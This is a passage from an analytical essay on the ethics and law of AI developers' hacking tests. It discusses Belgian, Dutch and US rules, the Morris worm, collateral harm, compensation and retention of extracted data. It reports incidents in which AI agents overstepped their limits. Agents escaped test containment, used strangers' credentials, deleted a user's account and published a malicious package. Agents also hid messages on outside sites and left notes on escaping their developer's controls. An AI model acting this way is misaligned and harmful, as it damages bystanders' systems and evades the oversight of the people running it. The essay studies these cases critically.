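A developer can still test security and measure its model in the same project. Access has to be *solely* for security testing, but the findings only have to be used *primarily* for security. If a developer sets out to find and report a flaw that criminals are already using against clinics, it seems acceptable to also record how well its model did. A developer that enters the clinics' systems to get a score fails the condition on access, even if it later sends them a useful list of flaws.

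Michigan lawmakers have made a similar distinction in a bill that would regulate large AI developers. The bill excludes evaluating a model from its definition of deploying one. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, Disclose.io (2026) points out that this protects a lab testing its own model but doesn't protect a researcher who uses that model to test someone else's system.

### Whether the entry was careful and necessary

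The second American condition concerns the design of a test, so a careful researcher can still meet it if an accident happens. Anyone who orders an intrusion has to decide beforehand what the agent may touch and make sure they can stop it. A careful design also needs limits that still work if the agent gets further than expected, as CodeWall's may have done when it gained the ability to change McKinsey's database.

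The Belgian rule against seeing how far one can get is harder for startups to follow. Once an agent has shown that a flaw is real, further exploration mostly shows how bad the consequences could be, which is also what attracts press coverage. Cathedral's agents reached several kinds of records. If each kind came from a separate flaw, each flaw may have needed its own demonstration. If one flaw led to all of them, the Belgian rule would probably have required Cathedral to stop sooner, unless Anthropic's bug bounty allowed it to continue.

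A developer whose models reached outside systems during a test can say that it designed the test to avoid harm by isolating it. This is a reason to blame the developer less, but the isolation no longer protected other people once it failed. The models then had instructions to attack and few instructions about taking care. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude models exploited weak passwords, deleted records and published a malicious software package. All of these are on or close to the Belgian list of methods likely to be disproportionate.

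Under the Dutch tests, Cathedral and CodeWall could probably show a public interest, given how many people's information was at risk. They would have more trouble showing subsidiarity, because both could have written to the owners first and asked exactly what they were allowed to test. The leaking tests fail subsidiarity by the developers' own standards, because the developers had planned to use a less intrusive method. An overreaching agent can nearly always tell its user that it could not get the figures, which is less intrusive.

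Under the Menlo principle of Justice, it matters whether those who bear the risk of research also share its benefits, which the legal tests mostly don't cover. If an ordered intrusion leads to a repair, the owner who bore the risk at least gets some of the benefit. In the July incident, Hugging Face bore the risk of a test that OpenAI was running to learn about its own models.

*6.4.4 Respect for Law and Public Interest*, from the same textbook, Bit by Bit, offers a quick but crude check on openness. Researchers should ask whether they would be comfortable seeing their procedures described on the front page of their local newspaper. OpenAI and Anthropic did publish accounts afterwards, which counts in their favour, but the check is most useful beforehand. It is hard to imagine OpenAI's managers being comfortable with a June news story that staff had seen supposedly isolated agents exchanging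 messages and let the run continue.

### One researcher and a thousand agents

Much of this guidance suits an individual researcher better than a company running many agents. Belgium explicitly protects companies, so a developer's size does not disqualify it, but the reporting rules become awkward at scale. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 agents, and each finds a flaw at a different Belgian organisation every day. For each day's findings, the developer must send 1,000 short reports within 24 hours and 1,000 full reports within 72 hours, with copies to the national centre. It can easily automate the writing, but someone at each organisation still has to decide whether the report is genuine, and the centre has to handle all of them.

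Proportionality also works differently, because somebody has to judge the total effect of many small actions. One login attempt is a small imposition on a clinic, and so is each of a million attempts judged separately. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a reviewer who looked at only one agent's actions would have badly underestimated the attack.

Good faith is also harder to establish. A lone researcher can reconsider at every step, but someone who launches a thousand agents may make one decision and leave the rest to them. That person can be sincere even if the agents act recklessly. A developer that wants the benefit of these rules should therefore have to show how it controlled its agents, including how many systems they could access and who monitored them.

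One answer is to require people to run the tests themselves, as the British plan would for accredited researchers, although The Record found that the plan did not address AI agents. That requirement seems too strict, because a researcher who has an agent run a harmless scan has done nothing worse than one who types the commands. She should be judged on whether she set sensible limits and can stop the agent.

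Large developers also need leniency less. A student who happens to find a flaw in a hospital's system cannot offer the hospital a contract or afford a good lawyer. An AI company can do both, and can insure itself against accidents. It may also be able to find far more flaws than the student, which is a reason to make permission easy for it to get, but a weak reason to let it enter systems without permission.

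### What the threat of prosecution deters

Researchers have good reasons to want legal protection. The Belgian centre says that fear of being sued often stops well-meaning people from looking for flaws and reporting them. In Slashdot's *The UK Finally Starts Reforming Its 'Computer Misuse Act'*, Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, describes how police came to his door after his research was wrongly linked to the 2017 WannaCry attack. A visit like that may lead researchers to stop looking for flaws in other people's systems, even if they are never charged.

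Informal tolerance does not solve this. Another British researcher told The Record about raising concerns with a senior police officer after entering a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups replied that a company cannot get insurance or instruct its staff on the basis of such an assurance.

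Protection can also be too narrow. Owners routinely want proof that a flaw is real before they act, so a researcher who must stop at the first sign of one may be unable to convince them. Jen Ellis, who advises the British government on cyber policy, also objects to limiting protection to certified researchers, which she says would "criminalise the individual, not the act". She is right that an uncertified hobbyist who does something harmless and useful has acted no worse than a certified professional who does the same.

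Researchers also argue that the law has to keep up with criminals. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 told Computer Weekly that attackers already use AI to find and exploit new flaws faster than people can deal with them, so a law that discourages defenders from using the same tools puts them further behind. This is a strong argument for clarifying that defenders may use agents, but a less persuasive one for entering systems uninvited, because defenders can do much of this work on private copies or with permission.

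A more permissive law need not help criminals much. The Record reports the industry's view that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive rules than Britain, and that none has reported difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals as a result.

AI developers can also discourage researchers by refusing to help with security work. Disclose.io examined ten state bills and found that none punishes researchers or protects good-faith research that uses an AI model. It expects developers with a legal duty to guard against cyberattacks to refuse more requests for such help, even when the system's owner has agreed to the work. It calls this an inference and notes that developers were refusing such requests before anyone drafted the bills. Still, a developer that wants others to excuse its own models' intrusions should be willing to help a researcher who has a signed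 contract.

Fear of prosecution can deter useful security research, which is a reason for leniency toward good-faith researchers. It is a much weaker reason for leniency toward AI developers whose hacking tests reach outside systems or whose agents exceed their authorization. That fear does some good if it makes developers check that their hacking tests are offline, although it could also make them slower to disclose intrusions.

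### Being spared punishment and acting rightly

Prosecutors may decline to charge someone for many reasons that have little to do with whether the person acted well. The evidence may be weak, or a trial might frighten off people who do useful work. Similarly, a head teacher may let off a pupil who admits to breaking a window, so that other pupils will own up in future, without deciding that it was all right to break it.

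The American policy works in much the same way, since the conduct remains an offence. Belgium goes further, because its courts can treat research that follows the rules as legally justified. DLA Piper's *Ethical hacking is now allowed under Belgian law* (2023) warned organisations that they could no longer fully control who would try to hack their systems. A Belgian clinic can hardly complain that nobody with authority allowed the test, because the legislature allowed it. A developer that follows the Belgian rules is therefore in a better moral position than one that relies only on its own judgment. But the clinic can still reasonably complain if a tester meets every deadline but runs the test on its busiest morning.

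A person can also act well while breaking the law. A British researcher who briefly confirms a flaw in a hospital's system, because the hospital would ignore an unconfirmed report, may be committing an offence, but most of us would thank her.

Developers whose tests reach systems they don't own may escape prosecution simply because nobody can prove they intended the access. Criminal law is right to be cautious here, since few of us would want to risk prison for every accident. But a developer that avoids trial this way still owes the system's owner the cost of the clean-up.

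## Accidental outages and harm to bystanders

People who break into or test computer systems sometimes cause unintended harm, often to people they have never heard of. The best-known early case is an experiment from 1988, when the internet was small and mostly connected universities, laboratories and military sites.

### The Morris worm

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote a program that copied itself from computer to computer. Quimbee's *United States v. Morris*, a summary of the later court case, explains that he wanted to show how poor network security was and released the program through a computer at MIT to hide its origin. He released it at about 8:30 p.m. on November 2, according to the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018), and within a day it had reached an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then online.

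Morris's worm destroyed no files, but it made so many copies of itself that computers slowed drastically or crashed. Morris had foreseen this danger, so the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy. He worried that administrators would fake a positive answer to keep it out, so he had it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would reach computers that already had it. When he realised what was happening, he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

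A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The version then in force punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and damaged information or prevented its authorised use, causing a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. The Second Circuit Court of Appeals disagreed in *United States v. Morris* (1991). It held that "intentionally" applied only to the access, partly because an earlier version of the law had mentioned the offender's state of mind twice and Congress had kept only the first.

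Another appeals court rejected a similar defence in 1996, as Kerr notes in the New York University Law Review. Congress has since divided the offence into grades, and intentional damage is now a more serious crime than accidental damage.

The ruling also seems fair as a moral rule, at least when a developer orders the intrusion. Someone who deliberately enters a stranger's computer has chosen to put it at risk, and is responsible for the damage even if they only meant to look around. The rule is less useful for judging a developer whose test accidentally reaches outside systems, because nobody chose to enter them.

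### Foreseen, foreseeable and unforeseeable harm

*Collateral damage* is unintended harm that someone causes while pursuing something else. Such harm is *foreseen* if the person knew it might happen, *foreseeable* if they should have known, and *unforeseeable* if even a careful person would not have known. Lack of intent is a good excuse only when the harm was unforeseeable.

Morris foresaw the danger of too many copies of his worm and took a precaution, so he was not indifferent. But if he had first run the worm on a few disconnected computers, he might well have discovered that the precaution didn't work. He also had no reliable way to stop the worm. AI developers can make both mistakes, even though they have had nearly forty years to learn from his.

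### The package that Claude published

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package while trying to break into a fictional company by getting the company's computers to install it. It used PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install their software, so anyone in the world could install the package. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

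Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which routinely install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malicious code. Most of these vendors probably lost little more than the time it took to analyse the package, since finding malicious code is their job. But one vendor's scanner exposed the company's credentials while installing the package, and Claude used them to enter the company's live database.

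Anthropic points out that Claude did not know this company existed when it uploaded the package. The company was a bystander at that point, and the harm to it was collateral damage. The harm stopped being collateral when Claude used the company's credentials, which made the company a target, even though Claude apparently thought the scanners were scripted characters in the exercise.

The harm could easily have been worse. Ordinary programmers had little reason to install the package, because no real package had used its name before. But Claude had picked the name because it appeared in the fictional company's instructions to its staff, not to protect anybody. Claude published three versions and was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out. PyPI's scanners and the time limit ended the incident without anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner noticing it.

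Nobody could have predicted which company would lose its credentials, but whether this kind of harm was foreseeable depends partly on how the exercise was supposed to work. Anthropic is unsure whether publishing a package was an intended solution, though it says this seems plausible. If it was, the test's builders had set a puzzle that could be solved by releasing malicious code. This was safe only if the model could not reach the real registry, so they would have had an especially good reason to check the connection.

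### A false tip to the police

An AI model can harm bystanders without entering any system. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which collects public tips about unsolved killings. Claude submitted a tip saying that it might know something about one of the murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic in October.

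If the tip had reached detectives, they might have spent days on it while other cases waited. A family might have heard about a new lead and later learned that it was false. The Philadelphia police said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers".

Anthropic could hardly have foreseen that Claude would visit this particular site. But anyone who sends a model to random pages with instructions to do things there should expect it to find some forms that people act on, such as complaints about a doctor or reports of a child in danger. An obvious precaution is to let the model fill in forms but block it from sending anything. Just telling it not to submit may not be enough, because in a separate case Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first.

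Here, too, somebody else's filter prevented the harm. That did not make Anthropic's conduct any more careful, and a developer that counts such cases as harmless will learn too little from them. Because the filter prevented a wasted investigation, Anthropic had none to pay for and mainly owed the police an explanation and a change in how it runs such tasks.

### Whether a test has knocked anyone else offline

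The clearest outage from an AI test happened at OpenAI, which was running the test. Its internal package server failed on July 4, after its agents had turned the server into a message board. OpenAI attributes the failure to sustained, high-volume agent activity, and Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that the agents overloaded the server.

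The agents had every reason to keep the server running, but they brought it down by using it too much. If agents can do this to a server at a large technology company, they could probably do it to a village clinic's. OpenAI could also investigate both the server and the agents, whereas a clinic would not know why its booking system had stopped working.

No published account documents an outage at an outside organisation caused by an AI developer's test. Anthropic's fuller assessment of its incidents describes the closest case. In the most aggressive of Claude Opus 4.7's four runs against a real company, the model deleted a user's account and stopped when the company's backend, the server side of its application, no longer responded. Anthropic does not give the cause. Claude may have overloaded the backend, the company may have shut it down, or it may have failed for an unrelated reason.

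Developers would find such outages hard to detect, so the lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring. Their transcripts record the model's actions and the responses it received. If a machine crashes a minute after the model has scanned it and moved on, the transcript may not show the crash. The owner is likely to restart the machine and blame the supplier. Two of the organisations that Claude entered had not noticed the intrusion, so we should not expect small businesses to trace an afternoon's downtime to a developer's test.

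A system can also be damaged and keep running. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 changed the settings on a stranger's machine to make it easier to access, and Anthropic's research model left a remote-control script on another system. Until somebody undoes such changes, a criminal may be able to use them too. The user whose account Opus 4.7 deleted had no part in the exercise and did not run the system the model was attacking.

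OpenAI's agents also used services that other people pay for or look after. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into and used a customer's account on Modal, a cloud platform, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Cloud platforms usually charge customers for the computing done on their accounts, so a customer can be billed for an intruder's use.

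*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers traced agents to at least 12 more websites, which the agents had been using as hidden message boards. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) cites a Reuters report that agents had hijacked a German wiki forum. Volunteers run many sites like these, and deleting a few hundred strange messages can take one of them an evening, though the harm is minor.

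### Sites that crawlers overload

Outages at other people's websites are much better documented for crawlers, the programs that AI companies use to collect text and images for their models. In January 2025 TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's crawler had taken down the website of Triplegangers, a seven-person company that sells 3D scans of human models. The crawler was trying to download the site's more than 65,000 product pages from hundreds of IP addresses at once. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for software projects, said in 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month, which cost Read the Docs more than $5,000 in bandwidth.

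Like the agents on OpenAI's package server, these crawlers did harm through the number of requests they made. The pages were public and each request was unobjectionable on its own, so the crawlers did not need to break in. A bookshop that welcomes browsers has not agreed to let 600 people come in together and take down every book. A website owner's tacit consent likewise covers ordinary use, and a crawler can exceed it without meeting a barrier.

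Harm from a crawler is in one way harder to excuse than harm from an agent that escapes from a test, since the company sends the crawler out deliberately and can easily limit its speed. After years of complaints, an AI company that lets its crawler flood a small site has foreseen the harm or certainly should have. However, crawlers often identify themselves, which escaped agents usually don't, so the site's owner knows which crawler to block and which company to ask to pay for the damage. Read the Docs, for example, contacted the company behind a crawler and discussed reimbursement.

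### One crash in 10,000

Probing many machines can carry a high risk of a crash even if a single probe almost never breaks anything, and developers rarely stop at a single probe. Anthropic's research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets in one run. If one probe in 10,000 crashed the machine it reached (an invented rate), the expected number of crashes would be 0.9. The chance that all 9,000 machines survived would be 0.9999^9,000, or about 41%, which leaves about a 59% chance of at least one crash.

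| Invented crash rate | Expected crashes in 9,000 probes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 59% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09 | 8.6% |

The last column assumes that crashes are independent, but they may not be, because many machines run the same software. In the extreme case, all 9,000 machines are identical and either all survive or all crash. The expected number of crashes is still 0.9, but it now comes from a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 9,000 crash. A developer that has seen only harmless scans may be running this risk without knowing it.

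Anthropic has not reported that any of the 9,000 targets crashed. But if a developer knew that the crash rate was about 1 in 10,000, it could not run such a scan and then call a crash unforeseeable. It would know that at least one outage was more likely than not, even if it could not say where.

The developer can reduce the danger by probing more slowly and skipping fragile kinds of machines. It can also start with a hundred targets and check that they all still work before continuing. An agent in a test that accidentally reaches outside systems will probably take none of these precautions, because it believes or assumes that the machines are part of the exercise.

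### Whether a small risk wrongs people who come to no harm

Suppose the scan crashes one clinic's server and the other 8,999 owners never notice it. The clinic clearly has a complaint, but the other owners may not, since nothing happened to them.

One argument that the owners whose machines did not crash were also wronged is that the developer treated all 9,000 owners in the same way. Whether a machine crashed depended on its software, which the developer knew nothing about. Similarly, a man who fires a rifle across your garden at night wrongs you even if he hits nothing.

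This argument seems too broad, because it would make nearly everything we do wrong. Whenever you drive to the shops, you impose a small risk of death on every pedestrian you pass, but you don't owe each of them an apology. If imposing any risk wronged people, we would all be wronging hundreds of strangers a week.

In 1972, the legal scholar George Fletcher distinguished risks that people impose on one another from risks that only one side imposes. Drivers expose one another to roughly equal risks, and they all benefit from being able to drive. A pilot who flies over a house exposes the people inside to a risk that they do not impose in return. On Fletcher's view, people can fairly complain about one-sided risks. A developer who scans a clinic's systems imposes a one-sided risk, because the clinic does not expose the developer to a similar one.

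In the developer's defense, machines on the internet receive unwanted scans all day, so one more adds very little to the risk. Volunteers such as DIVD also impose a one-sided risk, but it is easier to justify to the people who bear it because they receive the warnings, whereas the targets of an agent searching for a flag get nothing from the scan.

The size of the risk also depends on whether it is counted per owner or across the whole scan. Each owner faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of an outage, which most would accept for a modest benefit, but the developer faces a 59% chance of causing at least one. Some philosophers think that only the risk to each individual matters, because no single owner has a strong objection to the scan. But a developer that followed this rule could expand its scan to a million machines, and expect to crash 100 of them, without needing a better reason.

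The developer probably wronged the 8,999 owners slightly if it had no good reason to expose them to the risk, and not at all if it had a good reason and took care. Even if it wronged them, they have no losses for it to compensate, but their complaint is a reason for it to stop.

### Harm that is foreseen but not intended

Someone who probes uninvited in order to get flaws fixed may admit that a few machines will crash, and reply that this is only a side effect. The *doctrine of double effect*, which philosophers usually trace back to Thomas Aquinas, says that it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to cause it on purpose. It usually has four conditions:

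1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The person intends only the good effect.
3. The harm is not the means to the good effect.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the harm.

Suppose a council sprays a marsh to kill mosquitoes that carry a deadly fever, knowing the spray will also kill some of a beekeeper's bees. The council would be just as pleased if the bees survived, and their deaths do nothing to stop the fever. It probably meets all four conditions.

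A well-meaning prober easily meets the second condition of the doctrine of double effect, that the harm is not intended. It usually also meets the third, that the harm is not the means to the good result, because crashing a server does not help anyone find flaws. But a prober that takes a server down to prove that criminals could do so is using the outage as a means, so the outage is not justified under the doctrine.

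The first and fourth conditions are harder to meet, and showing that the harm was only a side effect satisfies neither. The first depends on whether entering without permission is wrong in itself. The prober and the owner disagree about that, so the prober cannot assume that it isn't. A light scan is easier to defend on this point than a login. The fourth requires the prober to account honestly for the harm, including outages it will never hear about.

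The philosopher Michael Walzer, writing about war in 1977, added that soldiers must try to reduce the danger to civilians as well as avoid aiming at them, and must accept some sacrifice to do so. A developer's sacrifice is fairly mild by comparison, since it has to run its scans more slowly, pay somebody to watch them, and give up some results.

The doctrine is less useful to a developer whose test leaks. It justifies harm that somebody has knowingly accepted for a good reason. Anthropic thought its test was offline, so it did not knowingly accept any harm to security vendors. A developer that now expects some of its tests to leak could try to use the doctrine, but it would have to explain why the results were worth the harm to strangers and why better containment would not have prevented that harm.

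An outage stops the clinic's patients from booking appointments and costs the clinic the same amount whether or not the prober intended it, which is one objection to the whole doctrine. But the prober's intentions still affect how much we should blame them and how closely we should watch them, because someone who wants an outage will try again if the first attempt fails, while someone who doesn't will be relieved.

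### The ship and the dock

In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the Minnesota Supreme Court decided who should pay when a crew damaged a dock to save its ship. The steamship had just finished unloading in Duluth when a violent storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The wind and waves repeatedly threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court agreed that the crew had acted prudently, but it still made the ship's owner pay because the crew had deliberately used the dock to save a more valuable ship.

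The crew were in much the same position as Feinberg's backpacker, who was right to break into the cabin but still owed its owner for the damage. If a developer's intrusion were justified but the developer refused to pay for an outage it caused, the clinic would be helping to pay for everybody else's protection.

*Vincent* does not support every claim against a developer. The court said the shipowner would not have been liable if the storm had thrown the ship against the dock without the crew choosing to hold it there. An ordered intrusion resembles the crew's choice, because somebody decides to put another person's property at risk, but a leaking test is more like the ship thrown by the storm. The reason for making the developer pay after a leak must therefore be either its negligence or its choice to do dangerous work for its own benefit.

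Paying for outages does not entitle a developer to crash whatever it likes. The ship's crew had no safe alternative and no time to negotiate, but a developer can usually offer the money beforehand and let the owners decide whether to take it. An AI company would also hardly notice the expense. If an outage costs the owner $5,000, the expected bill for scanning 9,000 machines is 0.9 × $5,000, or $4,500.

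### Who pays for the investigation

Owners have to investigate even harmless intrusions, as Spafford argued, and Hugging Face had to analyse the July attack before it knew that an American developer's test had caused it. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus models refused to analyse the attack logs, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. Anthropic's models presumably refused because safeguards against hacking cannot always distinguish an attacker from someone responding to an attack.

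Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He called the attack unprecedented and said it deserved an unprecedented response. The request for computing power seems to go beyond compensation, which would cover staff time, outside experts, new credentials and any lost business. There may be a good case for making OpenAI contribute to everybody's defences, but it is separate from the case for paying Hugging Face's costs, and OpenAI could reasonably accept one and dispute the other.

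The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Checking whether one test environment is offline is far cheaper than securing every machine that a model might find, so the people who ran the test should bear most of the cost. A developer might argue that careless victims should bear some of it. The security vendor let its scanner hold working credentials while running unknown software, which seems unwise for a company in that business, and a court might well reduce its compensation.

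Anthropic and Irregular can divide the cost of the damage between themselves. They may disagree about whose misunderstanding left the connection open, but the victims should not have to wait while they settle it. Anthropic said in July that it was working to repair the damage with the organisations it had reached. It can also help reduce the victims' costs, because its transcripts show what the models did. A victim working from its own logs would have to reconstruct this slowly and perhaps incompletely.

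Compensation works only if the victim and the developer can find each other. If a machine crashes during a scan of 9,000 machines, its owner will probably never learn who ran the scan, and so will never claim compensation. Developers could pay into a shared fund for owners who can show that an AI agent damaged their systems but not which company was running it. Even that would miss owners who restart the server without investigating, so a developer cannot treat compensation as a substitute for keeping its agents off other people's machines.

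## Keeping, deleting and using the data taken

Copied data is a longer-lasting problem than an outage, which is mostly over once the server is running again and the developer has paid for the repair. The developer may still hold the data months later, perhaps in more places than it knows about. The owner usually still has the original but has lost control over who else can read it.

### What the models took

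Extracted data is anything that a person or model copies from a system during an intrusion, including passwords and keys. OpenAI and Anthropic have described what their models obtained during tests:

| Intrusion | Data read or copied | Known handling afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs against one company | Credentials, several hundred rows of production data, users' email addresses and chat histories | Anthropic kept the transcripts and replayed one in experiments |
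| Claude Mythos 5 | A security vendor's credentials, which opened its live database | Anthropic published the transcript |
| Anthropic's research model | One company's credentials and files | Anthropic kept the transcript and replayed it |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Credentials and one person's personal information | Anthropic kept the transcript for METR to investigate |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Five customer datasets, four private code repositories, an internal database and many credentials | Agents spread copies across several services, and OpenAI preserved some of them |

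Production data means the records a company uses in its real business. In July, Anthropic called the Opus 4.7 case the most serious impact it had found. In one run from that case, the model counted 433 users and downloaded all their email addresses. Much of this production data was therefore about people.

The figure of five customer datasets comes from Hugging Face, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the figure covers only customer content and is easy to mistake for everything the agents reached. The agents also obtained dozens of keys to services that other companies run.

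Agents also took or read data in incidents that were not hacking tests. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal reached some non-public files, Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's salary details, and CodeWall's agent read McKinsey employees' search histories.

### Where a copy can travel

Suppose an agent in a leaking test opens one row of a pharmacy's database, containing a customer's name, phone number and prescription. The test's transcript records what the agent's tools return, so it now contains the row. The agent may also have saved the row to a file, and a network log or backup may hold another copy.

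Other people and programs then read the transcript. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for incidents, a Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Each of the later replays also fed earlier material to a model again. This work was valuable, but if one of those transcripts contained a customer's details, a company she may never have dealt with would have processed them many times.

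Outside reviewers may be the next to see the data. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts for an initial eight weeks. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike, as well as Wijk and colleagues. The agents' message board alone contained more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Agents had posted Hugging Face credentials there.

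The row can also end up in the model. Testing a model does not change its weights, so a test alone will not make it memorise the pharmacy customer's details, but later training on the transcript might. In reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, the practice runs are the training material. An intrusion during practice can therefore affect the model without anyone deciding to reuse a transcript. This worry is realistic because on May 13 an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs used a stranger's exposed login token to look for a file on Hugging Face.

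A developer that publishes the transcript loses control of the row altogether. Anyone may copy it, including another AI company's crawler.

### A private benchmark in a public dataset

Extracted data can spread beyond its first copy. On July 12, according to OpenAI, an agent downloaded a private 16-megabyte archive from Hugging Face, encrypted it and posted it in five parts to a public dataset. The archive was for CyberGym, a benchmark that measures how well models find flaws in software. Another agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one.

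A larger, 731-megabyte private CyberGym file went to a customer's workspace on Modal and, a few hours later, into OpenAI's research environment. By that evening, the file had been on the computers of at least three companies, and the person whose account it came from had chosen only one of those companies.

Encryption limited the damage from the smaller archive, because anyone who downloaded its five parts needed the key to read them. But others can also get the key. Elsewhere in the attack, agents publicly posted encrypted secrets from Hugging Face, and other agents downloaded and decrypted them. If the key to the archive appears in a transcript, anyone who can read the transcript can open the archive.

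A private benchmark loses much of its value if a crawler collects the questions and answers, because later models may train on them and score well without being any better at finding flaws. That would harm everyone who relies on the scores, including companies with no connection to Hugging Face. OpenAI has not reported that any outsider downloaded the archive, so this harm may never have happened. If the agent posted the copied rows unencrypted, they were probably a greater risk, even though there were only a few.

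Taking down a public copy of the data doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, so the developer should find out who downloaded it, if the hosting service keeps such records, and ask them to delete their copies. OpenAI preserved the material its agents had stored on another outside service before removing it from public view. That was the right order, because deleting the material first would have made it harder to work out what the agents had taken.

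### What a holder without permission owes

A developer has duties towards data that its models took, whether or not the intrusion was its fault. They are similar to the duties you have if you take the wrong suitcase off a train. You may open it to look for the owner's name, but not to read the letters inside. You should keep it safe, tell the owner and give it back, even if you made an honest mistake, because the suitcase still isn't yours.

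The duty to look no further than necessary still allows investigators to open some files. OpenAI's investigators found the Hugging Face credentials by opening files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, which suggested that the companies were investigating the same attack. If OpenAI had refused to open the files out of respect for Hugging Face's privacy, Hugging Face would have waited longer for an explanation. But the need to explain the attack gave OpenAI no reason to study Hugging Face's private code to see how a business partner builds its products.

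A program can examine much of the data in place of a person. If a company needs to warn 433 users, the developer can extract their addresses automatically and send the list to the company without any of the developer's employees reading it.

Isolating the data means keeping it from other AI models as well as curious staff. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a shared store on OpenAI's network, and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package server. The key was OpenAI's own, but an agent could have picked up someone else's password in the same way. Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business software showed that a developer should not assume its own storage is safe from people either.

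The developer needs to tell owners about passwords and keys first, because once an owner changes a password, every copy of the old one is useless, including copies nobody has found. Nobody can change a patient's past diagnosis, so the developer has to track down every copy of it.

Returning data can matter because the owner occasionally no longer has the original. If the company whose user account Opus 4.7 deleted had no backup, Anthropic's records might contain the only surviving copy of something that user wanted. A developer should therefore ask the owner before destroying any of the data.

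The owner should normally make that choice, and the developer should be honest about what it can do. If old backups will keep the data for another 90 days, the developer should say so rather than tell the owner that the data is gone.

### Deleting data and preserving evidence

A developer that deletes everything promptly may destroy the best evidence of what it did. On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. They demanded that it preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and communications, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* describes the letter as the standard first step before a lawsuit. The states also want records of any earlier break-in by an OpenAI agent.

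California, which did not sign that letter, served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and sued it in November. American courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, so OpenAI could hardly have deleted its records in August, even if Hugging Face's customers had asked it to. By contrast, the Portuguese rules for good-faith researchers require them to delete data within 10 days of the owner fixing the flaw.

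One argument for preserving the data is that a developer can delete it later but cannot undo a deletion. This is a good reason to wait, but keeping the data risks a leak, which cannot be undone either. If a medical record leaks, the harm to the patient is the same even if the developer was keeping it as evidence for a court.

Investigators can often do without the contents of the data, which makes the conflict between keeping and deleting it smaller than it looks. To show that agents took a dataset, investigators need to know which file the agents copied, when they copied it and where it went, but seldom need to read what it reveals about a particular person.

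A developer can keep proof of which files its agents took by recording a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody can reconstruct a large file from its code. Suppose OpenAI records the hash of a stolen dataset and then deletes the dataset. An investigator can later compute the hash of Hugging Face's original, and if the two match, OpenAI's agents had that exact file.

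Hashes protect short, predictable information badly. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer can hash them all and see which one matches. Hashing a whole file is therefore safer than hashing each entry in it. The method also fails if the owner later changes or deletes the original, so the developer should first get the owner to agree to keep an unaltered copy.

A hash is of little use to a prosecutor when the contents of a file are the evidence. The states, for example, specifically asked for any notes that OpenAI's agents had left for future versions of themselves, including advice on escaping the company's controls. It is especially important that future agents not read these notes, so OpenAI should keep them offline and out of its training data.

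A duty to preserve data does not give a developer permission to use it, just as keeping a stolen bicycle as evidence until the trial does not give police officers permission to ride it.

### Who should hold the data meanwhile

OpenAI has a conflict of interest when it holds evidence against itself. It may be tempted to delete embarrassing records, and it could train its models on any data it keeps. The victim also has a conflict of interest, because it may want compensation and could exaggerate what it lost.

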